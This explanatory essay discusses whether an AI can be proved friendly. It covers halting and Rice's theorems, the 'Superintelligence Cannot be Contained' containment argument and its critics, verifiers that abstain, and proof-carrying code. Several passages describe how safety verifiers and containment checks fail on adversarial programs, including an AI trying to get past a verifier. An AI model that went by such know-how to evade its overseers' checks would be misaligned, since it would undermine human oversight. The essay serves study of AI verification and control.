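# Can an AI Be Proved Friendly? Impossibility Theorems and Designs Built for Verification

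## What would it mean to prove an AI friendly?

A friendly AI is an artificial intelligence that reliably acts for people's good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), coined the term. He often spoke of wanting a friendly AI with a mathematical proof of its friendliness. People disagree about whether such a proof is possible. Sceptics point to mid-twentieth-century theorems by which no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it behaves safely. The usual reply is that an AI's builders don't need to judge every possible program, because they choose which one to build. The dispute belongs more to logic and computer science than to ethics, and most of its vocabulary comes from those fields.

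In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky defined friendliness by outward behaviour: the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition does not require any particular inner workings, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion took place, treats "Friendly" as a term of art, so a friendly AI need not be likeable, and adds that it need not be sentient. Yudkowsky rejected keeping the AI dim or feeding it false beliefs as ways to make it friendly, because he thought both would fail in the long run. Any guarantee would therefore have to hold for a system that might become far more capable than the people who built it.

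Around 2015, researchers largely replaced the term "friendly" with "aligned". In MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) used "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". The two terms are close in meaning, but "friendly" was defined by what a system does and "aligned" by what it aims for, so a system with good goals and bad information could be aligned without being friendly.

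Soares and Fallenstein use an experiment by Bird and Layzell to illustrate why one might want a proof and not just a long record of good behaviour. Bird and Layzell set an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The search found a design that used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation with only the features that seemed relevant would never have found this design. A more intelligent system could find stranger shortcuts, so Soares and Fallenstein want a formal understanding of what problem the system is supposed to solve and why this particular system should solve it. That is somewhat less than a finished proof, but it is a step towards one.

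### One small program

A program is a finite text of instructions that turns an input into an output. One example, Abs, comes from the beginners' guide to Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof tools. Abs takes a whole number x and returns −x if x is below zero; otherwise it returns x. So 3 and −3 both give 3.

A specification is the formal statement of what a program must do. A first specification for Abs, which should return the absolute value of its input x, might require only that the output is never negative. A program that ignores its input and always returns 0 also meets this requirement. Adding a clause that the output must equal either x or −x leaves only the absolute value function. Nobody knows what clause would do the same for "beneficial", and Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI may have to learn what to value because people cannot write it down.

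Both specifications describe what Abs computes, not how its code is written. Computer scientists call such a property semantic. Containing an "if", by contrast, is a structural property. Rewriting Abs to square x and take the positive square root would remove the "if" but leave every semantic property unchanged. Semantic properties are harder to check than the presence of an "if", which one can find by reading the code.

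They are still open to proof. In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, Barendregt and Wiedijk observe that programs are mathematical objects, because they belong to a precisely defined language, so one can state and prove theorems about them. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which either is an axiom or assumption or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. For example, one rule lets us derive A from "A and B". The proof for Abs has two cases. If x is below zero, Abs returns −x, which is above zero and is one of the two permitted values. If x is zero or more, Abs returns x, which is not negative and is the other permitted value. Every whole number falls under one of these cases, so we can prove that Abs meets its specification on infinitely many inputs without running the program.

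A proof checker is a small program that confirms each step of a proof without having to find the proof. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022), an essay on the design of proof software, points out that a person who "absolutely distrusts the supplied proof" can write the checker. That person then has to trust only the rules of logic and the checker, which is short enough to read.

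A verifier has a harder job, because it receives a program and a specification with no proof attached and has to determine whether the program meets the specification. A sound verifier never approves a bad program, and a complete one approves every good program. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Practical tools generally keep soundness and give up completeness. The guide to Dafny warns that an error message may mean that the code is wrong, or only that the tool failed to find a proof. For instance, suppose the specification for Abs, an absolute-value function, requires only that the result is never negative. Dafny then reports a failure when asked to confirm that Abs turns 3 into 3, even though it does, because at that point the tool relies only on the specification, which would also allow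 0 or 17.

A yes-or-no question is decidable if a single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Deciding whether programs meet a given specification would take a verifier that is sound, complete and certain to finish.

### Four jobs that are easy to confuse

People arguing about provable friendliness often conflate testing a program, checking a supplied proof, finding a proof for one program, and deciding for all programs whether each is friendly. These tasks differ enormously in difficulty.

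Testing means running the program on some inputs and checking the outputs. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. An essay on that remark, *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, notes an exception that Dijkstra also allowed, which is that a finite set of possible inputs can be tested in full. Suppose Abs runs on 32-bit numbers, which go from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The absolute value of the lowest input is one more than the highest number in the range, so in many programming languages Abs returns −2,147,483,648, which is negative. That is the only failure among some 4.3 billion inputs. A computer can test all of them in seconds, but a tester who tries a random million will almost certainly miss the failure. Testing every 64-bit number would take more than 580 years at a billion tests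 a second. Someone attempting a proof would find the problem straight away, because the step from "x is below zero" to "−x is above zero" holds for ordinary whole numbers but fails for 32-bit ones.

Checking a supplied proof takes little computing time. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a system in which the kernel, the core program of an operating system, published a safety policy. Anyone who wanted the kernel to run their code had to attach a formal proof that the code obeyed the policy. The kernel checked the proof, so safety did not depend on trusting the sender. For the trial programs, which filtered network traffic, this one-time check took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the code then ran with no safety checks. Necula and Lee reported that the main practical difficulty was producing the proofs.

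Alan Turing produced one by hand in June 1949, for a program that calculates factorials by repeated addition. Wiedijk, in *A large routine*, describes the method, whose main ideas are still in use. Turing wrote down statements that stay true each time the program goes round its loops, and from these it follows that the final answer is right. A separate argument used a quantity that keeps changing in one direction towards a limit, so the program must stop. (The printed paper contained several transcription errors, according to the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8*, which is a decent advertisement for machine checking.)

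In principle, a machine can also find proofs. It lists all possible proofs in order of length, runs the checker on each and stops at the first that works. This search will eventually reach a proof if one exists, though perhaps not within the lifetime of the universe. Otherwise it runs forever, and a person watching it has no general way to tell whether it will stop.

Undecidability theorems concern whether a single verifier can correctly decide the safety of every program. They do not apply to one program taken alone, because the correct answer for that program is either yes or no, and a trivial algorithm that always prints that answer is right. The hard part is knowing which trivial algorithm to pick, which requires a proof.

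### The halting problem

The best-known undecidable question is whether a given program, started on a given input, ever stops. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the usual argument. Suppose some procedure H always gives the correct answer. Programs are texts, so a program can take another program, or itself, as input. We could then write a program q that takes any program p as input and uses H to determine whether p would stop when given itself as input. If H outputs yes, q loops forever; if H outputs no, q stops. When q is given itself as input, it stops if and only if it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

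Hamkins and Nenu show that Turing's 1936 paper contains neither the halting problem nor the self-referential proof that it is undecidable, though textbooks commonly credit the paper with both. Turing designed the machines in that paper to run forever, and the word "halt" does not appear in it. He did prove other questions undecidable, including whether a program will ever print a given symbol, which is easy to translate into the halting problem and back. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential proof in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu think it is still reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

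H would have been extremely powerful. One can write a short program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Applying H to that program would settle Goldbach's conjecture, and the same method would settle any other conjecture that a single checkable counterexample would refute. Running the program is no substitute for H, because a program that has run for a year without stopping may still stop tomorrow.

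Many individual programs can still be proved to halt. Abs halts because it has no loop, and Turing proved in 1949 that the factorial program halts. Halting is undecidable because no single method works for every program. Rice's theorem, from 1951, extends the result from halting to every non-trivial semantic property of programs, including most of what anyone would mean by safety.

### The theorem Yudkowsky wanted

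Yudkowsky described the theorem he had in mind for an AI in a March 2010 comment on Ben Goertzel's blog post *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* (2010). Goertzel, an AI researcher, was then his colleague at the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. Yudkowsky complained that the post's first version attacked "a bit of a strawman", and Goertzel rewrote it to quote the comment.

The theorem concerns a particular AI and a goal function, a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are. Its first part is that the AI will try to score as high as it can, given its beliefs. Its second part is that the AI can be proved to reliably keep "this entire property (including this clause)" through every self-modification, whether it rewrites its own code or builds a successor. In symbols, F(A) holds for an AI called A if A tries to maximise the goal function given its beliefs, and F(B) also holds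 for every version B that A produces by self-modification. The words in brackets extend the guarantee to all later versions. Without them, an AI could satisfy the theorem by producing a second version that pursues the goal but is free to produce a third that does not.

Like the Abs example, proving an AI friendly involves a program, a specification and a proof that covers every case. But while "not negative" already has an exact meaning, "tries" and "beliefs" would need definitions in terms of the program's code and memory before anyone could start the proof.

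The proof Yudkowsky had in mind would cover only what happens inside "the highly deterministic environment of a CPU", the computer's processor, and therefore only the AI's reasoning. He was explicit that it would not establish a good outcome in the physical world. An AI with a false belief about a drug could poison its patients and still satisfy the theorem. Goertzel called an AI with the proved property "internally" rather than "physically" friendly, and thought physical friendliness even harder to prove. Because the 2001 definition concerned external behaviour, even a complete proof of the 2010 theorem would establish only part of what "friendly" originally meant.

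The halting argument rules out a verifier that is right about every possible program, but it does not rule out Yudkowsky's theorem, which concerns a single AI. The builders could design that AI for verification, choosing a structure that lets them find a proof. In posts later the same month, including *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010), Goertzel guessed that such a theorem would not be very hard to prove if some basic part of the AI's structure were held fixed and unlimited self-modification were given up. He did not give a finished proof, and it is not obvious how much an AI would lose under these restrictions. The remaining question is whether anyone can choose a system that is intelligent enough to be worth building and verify it.

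## What do the impossibility theorems say about arbitrary AI systems?

Rice's theorem applies to arbitrary programs, including ones generated at random or written by an adversary. It concerns the function a program computes, which is the full table of its outputs for each input, with a blank wherever the program runs forever. Two programs with the same table compute the same function, however different their code looks. A property of functions is trivial if every computable function has it or none does. "Returns the absolute value", "never outputs 17" and "gives some answer to every input" are all non-trivial, because some computable functions have each property and others don't.

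By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program computes a function with a given non-trivial property. Let φ_P be the function that program P computes, and let S be a set of computable functions, such as the safe ones. If S is neither empty nor the set of all computable functions, then {P : φ_P ∈ S} is undecidable.

### The proof

Suppose there were a perfect safety verifier V, which takes any program and always returns a correct verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". Pick any program M and any input w, and suppose we want to know whether M stops on w. We write a new program, Q:

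```
def Q():
    simulate(M, w)
    unsafe_function()
```

The first line runs M inside an interpreter that ignores any instruction to act on the outside world. Without this precaution, M itself might do something unsafe, and the argument would fail. Q reaches the second line only if M stops, so Q is unsafe if M stops on w and safe if M runs forever.

Now we give Q to V. If V answers "unsafe", M stops on w, and if it answers "safe", M never stops. Writing Q is mechanical text editing, and V always finishes, so we have a method that decides whether M stops on w for every M and w. No such method exists, so V doesn't exist either. The proof applies to any algorithm V, whether it reads the code, runs it for a century or is itself a superintelligence.

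To prove the theorem for every non-trivial property, we use the silent program, which loops forever on every input and never outputs anything. Suppose it has the property. Since the property is non-trivial, some program B lacks it. We build a program Q that, on input x, first simulates M on w and then runs B on x. If M stops, Q computes the same function as B and lacks the property. If M never stops, Q computes the same function as the silent program and has the property. A verifier for the property would again reveal whether M stops. If the silent program lacks the property, we choose a B that has it, and the same argument works with the verdicts reversed.

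An AI can also do harm without outputting anything, for instance by opening a valve during a calculation that never ends. Such actions are not part of the function in Rice's theorem. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a version that includes them. If a rule depends only on a program's visible actions, and some programs keep it while others break it, then no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it keeps the rule.

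If a program breaks a prohibition such as "never open the valve", we can find out by running it and waiting. But no procedure can eventually confirm every program that keeps the rule without ever confirming one that breaks it. If such a procedure existed, we could run it alongside the program until it confirmed the program or the valve opened. One of the two would eventually happen, so we would again have the perfect verifier that the theorems rule out.

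Duties are harder to verify than prohibitions. For the rule "eventually answer every request", Pérez-Acle shows that no general procedure can confirm either every program that keeps the rule or every program that breaks it. One program in the proof receives request number n, simulates another program, M, for n steps, and answers only if M has not stopped by then. It answers every request if and only if M never stops. A second program waits for M to stop before it answers anything, so it breaks the rule if and only if M never stops. Confirming that the first program keeps the rule, or that the second breaks it, would mean confirming that M runs forever, which no general procedure can do. This matters for friendliness because Yudkowsky's 2001 definition includes actions that benefit people as well as the absence of harmful ones.

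### From halting to harm

The best-known application to AI is by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They assume that somebody has already defined harm precisely and written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a programming language. The remaining task is to apply the definition, which they call the containment problem and split in two. The harming problem is to compute a function Harm(R, D), which returns "true" if running program R on input D would harm humans and "false" otherwise. D is the state of the world as the machine receives it. The control problem is to compute Control(R, D), which uses Harm to let R run on D if and only if it would do no harm.

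Their proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs a program T on an input I and then calls HarmHumans(), a routine that harms humans in finite time. This is Q under another name. HaltHarm does harm if and only if T halts on I, so a working Harm function would solve the halting problem. The harming problem is therefore undecidable. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude from this that containment is also incomputable, assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program.

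Press coverage overstated what the proof shows. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge complained in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that many popular summaries presented the paper as a refutation of safe AI design in general. The paper's title contributed to this misreading, but its text is more careful. The corollary is that "no single algorithm" solves an arbitrary instance of the containment problem, and according to the paper's glossary, the halting theorem still allows people to predict whether some programs will halt.

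### Does safety fall under Rice's theorem?

Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, but they state it too broadly, as if every non-trivial property of a Turing machine were undecidable. A Turing machine is the simplest standard model of a computer. It has a tape of symbols and a finite table of states that determines what the machine writes and where it moves next. Having fewer than 100 states is a non-trivial property, but anyone can decide it by counting the states in the table.

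Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, bases an objection on this error. Fox defines a trait as any set of Turing machines. A trait is semantic if, whenever it includes one machine, it includes every other machine that computes the same function, and syntactic otherwise. Rice's theorem applies only to semantic traits. It doesn't cover the number of states a machine has, or any trait with a time limit, because a programmer can slow a machine down with useless loops without changing its function.

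Fox then argues that much of what people want from an AI is syntactic. Suppose a machine writes a secret on its tape, erases it and gives a harmless answer. It computes the same function as a machine that never touched the secret, but it doesn't count as contained, as the other machine does, because someone watching its tape could have read the secret. Morality may also involve speed. Fox imagines a self-driving bus carrying twenty schoolchildren, with less than a second to choose between a cliff, a cyclist and an oncoming car. If it takes too long to decide, it goes over the cliff, however good its eventual decision. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem leaves open whether anyone can decide which machines are contained or moral. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues instead that safety is semantic because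 it is about what a system does.

Fox is right about what Rice's theorem covers, but also proves that a trait it doesn't cover can still be undecidable. For example, "is safe and has an even number of lines" is syntactic, since adding a blank line can make it false. A verifier for this trait would still give us a verifier for safety, because we could add a blank line to any program with an odd number of lines before submitting it.

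Time limits don't help much either. Pérez-Acle's trick of simulating M a little further for each new request still works if the program instead simulates M on w for n steps on an input of length n, or for fewer if time is short. It gives a harmful answer if M has stopped and a harmless one if it hasn't. This program can meet any reasonable deadline that grows with the length of the input, and its answers are all harmless if and only if M never stops. So whether a program always answers in time and never harmfully is undecidable as well. The exception is a deadline that doesn't grow with the input, because the program can then read only a limited amount of its input, and a finite number of test runs covers every case.

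Whether safety is semantic therefore depends on the definition. Rice's theorem applies directly if only the final answers count. It doesn't apply if speed or the handling of secrets counts too, but the halting argument usually still works with small changes. The harming theorem doesn't depend on Rice's theorem, because HaltHarm is a direct reduction from the halting problem. Fox's objection is stronger against a side claim in the same paper, that nobody could decide whether a machine is intelligent, because Alfonseca and colleagues supported that claim only with Rice's theorem.

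### Other impossibility results

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than forty impossibility results that bear on AI and sort them by what goes wrong. Rice's theorem belongs to the group they call deduction, together with Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem, and they treat the containment result as a corollary of Rice's. Their other groups concern different difficulties:

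- Induction: finite experience fits too many possible explanations.
- Indistinguishability: the available data cannot separate two hypotheses. For example, a person's behaviour alone doesn't reveal which parts of it come from their preferences and which from bad planning.
- Trade-offs: several desirable conditions cannot all hold together, as in Arrow's theorem about voting.
- Intractability: a solution exists in principle but takes too much time or memory.

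The grouping is useful because these results obstruct different tasks. The result about preferences is an obstacle to writing the specification, while Rice's theorem is an obstacle to checking every program against it, even if the specification is perfect.

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that "100% guarantees of safety" can't be proved, but that probabilistic guarantees are attainable. They give two reasons, the limits of deductive systems and the fact that nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. The second is a serious problem for any claim about what an AI will do outside its computer, but the first doesn't support so general a conclusion. The proof that Abs, the small program for absolute values, never returns a negative number is a complete mathematical guarantee, and Rice's theorem doesn't weaken it.

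### Verifiers that may answer "don't know"

The theorem rules out a verifier that is sound, complete and certain to finish. A verifier can still be sound and certain to finish if it doesn't have to be complete. A crude one searches a program's text for the forbidden instruction, approves the program if the instruction isn't there, and otherwise answers "don't know". It always finishes, and it never approves a bad program as long as that instruction is the only way to perform the forbidden act. But it also answers "don't know" for safe programs that contain the instruction only in a branch that never runs.

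For this reason, one practical conclusion in the containment paper is wrong. Alfonseca and colleagues write that, at best, people will have to live with a small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. That is true if the verifier must always answer yes or no, but one that may abstain can have an error rate of exactly zero, though it will fail to approve some good programs.

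Every sound verifier fails to approve infinitely many safe programs. For any such verifier A, Pérez-Acle constructs one example, a program that searches for A's approval of it and performs the forbidden act if it finds that approval. If A approved the program, it would misbehave, and A would not be sound. So A never approves it, and the program is safe because it searches forever and does nothing else. Pérez-Acle built programs of this kind for four simple verifiers, and each was as long as the verifier plus a wrapper of about 940 characters.

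Ordinary programs are much easier to verify. When Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small machine language, sound methods settled the safety question for 98.2% of them without error. In a sample of 2.2 million longer random programs, only 1.6% were unsafe, and all of those could be identified within 128 steps. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". However, random programs are a poor stand-in for an AI, and an AI trying to get past a verifier would be an adversarial case.

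Anyone who knows that A is sound can use the argument above to prove that Pérez-Acle's awkward program is safe. We could therefore add the program to A's list of approved programs, so no single program defeats every verifier. But the improved verifier, A′, misses another program built in the same way around A′.

### An undecidable class and an unprovable program

Even if no algorithm can decide safety for a whole class of programs, a particular safe program in that class may still have a proof of safety, though people often confuse the two questions. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

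Some single programs are still hard to judge. One of Pérez-Acle's examples searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and performs the forbidden act if it finds one. The program is safe only if the conjecture is true, which is an open problem. A test run found no counterexample among the even numbers up to 2,000,004, but that proves very little. The difficulty may only be that we don't yet know enough, and someone may still find a proof.

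There are also programs whose safety a given theory can never prove. ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice) is the usual foundation of modern mathematics. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) describes a machine that lists every theorem derivable from ZFC's axioms and stops if it reaches a contradiction such as 0 = 1. A modified version, called Z here, calls an unsafe function instead of stopping.

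1. Z misbehaves if and only if ZFC contains a contradiction. So Z is safe if and only if ZFC is consistent.
2. This equivalence is elementary enough to prove within ZFC itself.
3. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if ZFC is consistent, then ZFC cannot prove that it is consistent.
4. Suppose ZFC could prove that Z is safe. By step 2 it could then prove its own consistency, which step 3 rules out.

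So if ZFC is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians assume, Z is safe but ZFC cannot prove it. A verifier that approves only systems it can prove safe in ZFC will therefore never approve Z. Showing that ZFC also cannot prove Z unsafe requires a slightly stronger assumption than consistency.

Such programs don't have to be large. Yedidia and Aaronson's machine had 7,910 states. It relied on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman that has no published proof, according to *Logical independence*, a page by bbchallenge, an online collaboration that studies how long small Turing machines can run. Others soon found smaller machines that did not need Friedman's result. By August 2025 the record was 432 states, and in October 2026 it fell four times in eleven days, to 215, partly with help from ChatGPT and Claude. bbchallenge links to computer-checked proofs for the last three machines. But people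 built all these machines specifically to encode the consistency of set theory, and nobody has shown that a program written to do a useful job has this defect.

A stronger theory, such as ZFC plus an axiom that certain very large infinite sets called subtle cardinals exist, can prove Z safe. But there is also a safe program that the stronger theory can't prove safe, and bbchallenge's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), reports one with 493 states. Gumbau Mezquita uses Gödel's theorem to argue that whatever formal framework people choose for verifying a general AI, some safe systems will have no proof of safety in it. The argument is correct, and Z is an example for ZFC, but it doesn't show that any particular AI is one of those systems. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can verify one fixed system at one moment.

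The order of the quantifiers keeps all this straight. Write ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is". Undecidability means that for every verifier there is some program on which it fails to give the right answer:

∀V ∃P (V gives no correct verdict on P)

Swapping the first two quantifiers gives ∃P ∀V, "there is a program on which every verifier fails". That is false, because for any single program, some verifier that always gives the same answer is right.

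Provability has the same pattern. Let T be any theory that proves only true statements about programs and whose proofs a machine can check, and write T ⊬ for "T does not prove":

∀T ∃P (P is safe, and T ⊬ "P is safe")

This follows from undecidability. If T proved every safe program safe, we could decide whether any program is safe by running it while searching for a proof, since either the program would eventually do something unsafe or the search would find a proof. Here too the swapped version, that some safe program can't be proved safe in any theory, is false. For any safe program P, we can add "P is safe" to ZFC as an axiom, and the new theory proves it in one line. But nobody who doubted the program would accept that axiom, so a proof is useful in practice only if it's in a theory that people already have reason to trust.

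Somebody who wants to build a safe AI needs a different statement. For one trusted theory T, they need a single program that is useful and that T proves safe, with ⊢ for "proves":

∃P (P is useful, and T ⊢ "P is safe")

Neither theorem contradicts this claim. If "useful" means only computing absolute values, the claim is plainly true, and Abs is an example.

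## Does choosing the design answer the impossibility theorems?

The usual reply to the impossibility theorems is that an AI's builders choose which program to build, and they need only one that is useful and has a proof of safety. They can write the program and its proof together, and discard any design they can't prove safe. Every verifier fails on some program, but the builders don't have to build that one, so the theorems don't show that a provably friendly AI is impossible.

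The argument is valid, but it shows only that the impossibility theorems don't rule out a provably friendly AI. The claim that no AI can be proved friendly covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single example would refute it. The argument doesn't supply one, and someone would still have to design such an AI and prove it friendly.

### Lemmas and computer chips

People were making this reply about fifteen years before Alfonseca and colleagues published their containment paper. In September 2005, on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, Goertzel listed automatic checking of program correctness among several things to develop, and called it "straightforward though subtle". Another correspondent, Mikko, objected that the general task is impossible because no algorithm can tell whether two arbitrary Turing machines are equivalent. (This follows from Rice's theorem, since computing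 the same function as a given machine is a non-trivial semantic property.) Mikko added that people were nevertheless working on tools that could verify quite a lot, such as the absence of deadlocks, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever.

Goertzel (2005), in *Formal Verification of Functional Programs*, admitted to speaking sloppily and narrowed the claim to proving that a program has "certain properties of interest". One example was a framework for the programming language Haskell that let programmers support a claim about a program with a formal proof, tests or just "I say so". Another was a method for proving that two parts of a program never interact, even though they share memory. Goertzel thought safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need methods like these because a bug could stop a supposedly friendly architecture from being friendly.

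Yudkowsky gave his own version on a mailing list that same month. MIRI's October 2013 blog post *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* quotes it in a footnote. He wrote that no known algorithm working alone could prove a CPU's design correct within the age of the universe, but that engineers can get machine-checked proofs if people choose the lemmas, the intermediate results used to prove the main one.

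A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers shows how much checking a lemma can save. There are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and at a billion tests a second, trying them all would take hundreds of billions of times the age of the universe. Suppose the designer builds the circuit as a chain of 64 identical stages. Each stage takes one bit from each number, a and b, plus a carry c from the stage before, and outputs a sum bit s and a new carry c′. A stage is correct if a + b + c = s + 2c′, which takes only eight cases to check. The lemma is that after k stages, the number formed by the sum bits so far, plus 2ᵏ times the current carry, equals the sum of the numbers formed by the last k bits of each input. If this holds after k stages, the equation for a single stage implies that it holds after k + 1, and so after all 64. Modern tools can verify a simple adder without help, but the same principle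 applies to harder circuits. The proof is short because the designer chose a repetitive structure and knew which lemma to prove about it.

A chip has finitely many possible states, so its correctness is decidable in principle and the halting theorem doesn't apply. Yudkowsky's chip example therefore shows that human insight can make an astronomically long check short, but not that it can overcome undecidability. Builders who need only one proof don't have to overcome it.

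Yudkowsky also explained that he wanted proofs because, if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten. The steps are not "independent sources of failure", as they can be in an ordinary engineering argument. If each step of such an argument has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, ten steps are all right about 99% of the time, but ten thousand only about once in 22,000. He hoped that the reliability of proofs would let an AI rewrite itself many times without drifting from its goals.

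MIRI was more guarded by 2013. Its staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because people took it to mean a 100% guarantee. The post summed up the institute's view as "If we prove it correct, it might work", whereas without a proof it would certainly fail. MIRI also didn't expect anyone to verify an entire AGI. It suggested that builders might give an agent several layers of control and design only the top one for formal proof. Choosing a design may therefore include choosing which part to verify.

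### A calculator that may not add

The reply's defenders have a simple way to show that something is wrong with the impossibility argument, which is to apply it to addition. Consider this program, whose inputs are whole numbers from zero up and which contains some other program M:

```
def strange_add(a, b):
    if stops_within(M, a):    # run M for a steps
        return a + b - 1
    return a + b
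```

If M never stops, strange_add always returns the right sum. If M stops at step one million, strange_add is right when a is below a million and wrong otherwise. So strange_add adds correctly if and only if M runs forever. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it runs forever, so none can decide for every program whether it adds two numbers.

Someone who reasons from Rice's theorem straight to the impossibility of a provably friendly AI should therefore also conclude that nobody can build a calculator and prove that it adds. But here is one:

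```
def add(a, b):
    while b > 0:
        a = a + 1
        b = b - 1
    return a
```

Each pass through the loop leaves a + b unchanged and reduces b by one. The loop must therefore end, and when it does, b is zero and a equals the original sum. This two-sentence proof uses the method Turing used in 1949. The existence of strange_add makes no difference, because someone who wants a calculator doesn't have to write it.

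Addition is an easy case because everybody agrees on its one-line specification. The example shows only that a particular program can be proved to have a property even when no algorithm decides that property for all programs. Showing that no friendly AI can be proved friendly requires a further premise that is true of AIs and false of calculators. Alfonseca and colleagues proposed that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, and Mark Waser proposed that learning and provability are incompatible. Either premise might be true, but Rice's theorem doesn't establish it.

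### Making the builder supply the proof

The reply also needs a procedure for people who don't trust the builder. Proof-carrying code, which Necula and Lee described in 1996, is a working example. The kernel requires a safety proof with every program, so it never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe.

In one of Necula and Lee's illustrations, the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user's process. An entry has two parts, a tag and a data word. Users may install their own code in the kernel, and that code may read its own entry. It may change the data word only if the tag is not zero, and it may not touch anybody else's entry. The kernel promises that the following will be true whenever it starts the code:

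readable(tag) ∧ readable(data) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 → writable(data))

Suppose a user submits a program with four instructions:

1. Read the tag.
2. If the tag is zero, go to instruction 4.
3. Write a new value to the data word.
4. Return.

The kernel works backwards through the program and collects what must be true for each instruction to be allowed. Instruction 4 needs nothing. Instruction 3 needs the data word to be writable. Because of the test in instruction 2, that matters only if the tag is not zero. Instruction 1 needs the tag to be readable. The result is a formula called the verification condition:

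readable(tag) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 → writable(data))

If this formula follows from the kernel's guarantee, the program can't break the rules. The proof is trivial here because both halves of the formula are already part of the guarantee. Without instruction 2, the formula would be readable(tag) ∧ writable(data). That doesn't follow from the guarantee, because the tag might be zero, so no proof would exist and the kernel would reject the program.

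In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula has both the producer and the consumer work out the condition, which is a mechanical step. The producer needs it to write the proof, and the consumer needs it to confirm that the proof is about the code that arrived. Altering the code or the proof on the way will usually make the check fail, and an altered version that still passes is still safe. The consumer has to trust only the short checking program and the soundness of the safety policy.

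Loops are harder because working backwards through one would never end. The producer must attach an invariant, a statement that stays true on every trip round the loop. In one of Necula's examples, a hand-optimised routine adds up the numbers in a list, and the invariant is that one register holds a list of the right type and another holds an integer. The person who wrote the loop generally knows why it works, and the invariant, like Yudkowsky's human-chosen lemma, puts that knowledge in a form that a machine can check.

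The technique gets round undecidability by changing the question. Let π be a proposed proof in a theory T. The set of pairs

{(P, π) : π is a proof in T that P is safe}

is decidable, because a checker only has to go through π line by line. The set of programs for which some such π exists is not decidable. Proof-carrying code asks the consumer only the first question and leaves the producer to search for π. As a verifier it is sound and certain to finish, and it gives up completeness, because it turns away safe programs whose authors couldn't find a proof.

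Necula and Lee generated the proofs for their network filters automatically, but those filters had no loops, and they warned that nobody can fully automate the task in general. A producer who gets stuck can change the program instead. Adding a check that runs along with the code slows the program somewhat but often makes the proof easy. Instruction 2 above is such a check, useful to a programmer who can't prove in advance that the tag is never zero, and including it is a very small example of designing for verification.

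Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, similarly propose that people state requirements and then build AGIs that provably satisfy them, with advanced AI doing much of the verification. They expect this to become feasible soon and call it the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. Proof-carrying code suggests that letting an AI help needn't be circular, because a trusted checker can verify a proof from an untrusted source.

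### Short programs, long proofs

The reply is most convincing for programs that somebody wrote for a purpose. Programmers usually have some reason to expect their code to work, and a formal proof spells out that reason in full. Verification researchers therefore assume that they are dealing with programs a person would write and want to run, and their tools often succeed on such programs. But the field has no accepted definition of that class, so the claim that its members are easy to verify rests on a good deal of encouraging experience rather than a theorem. One could define the class by example, say as all the software in one release of an operating system, but that definition would exclude a future AI.

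A program can also be short, clear and purposeful and still be very hard to verify. According to the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, all the points where a certain function of complex numbers, the zeta function, equals zero have a real part of exactly ½, except for some well-understood "trivial" ones. A mathematician could write a program that checks the nontrivial zeros in order and stops if it finds one with a different real part. The mathematician would know exactly what the program was for but, until November 2026, would have had no idea how to prove that it runs forever.

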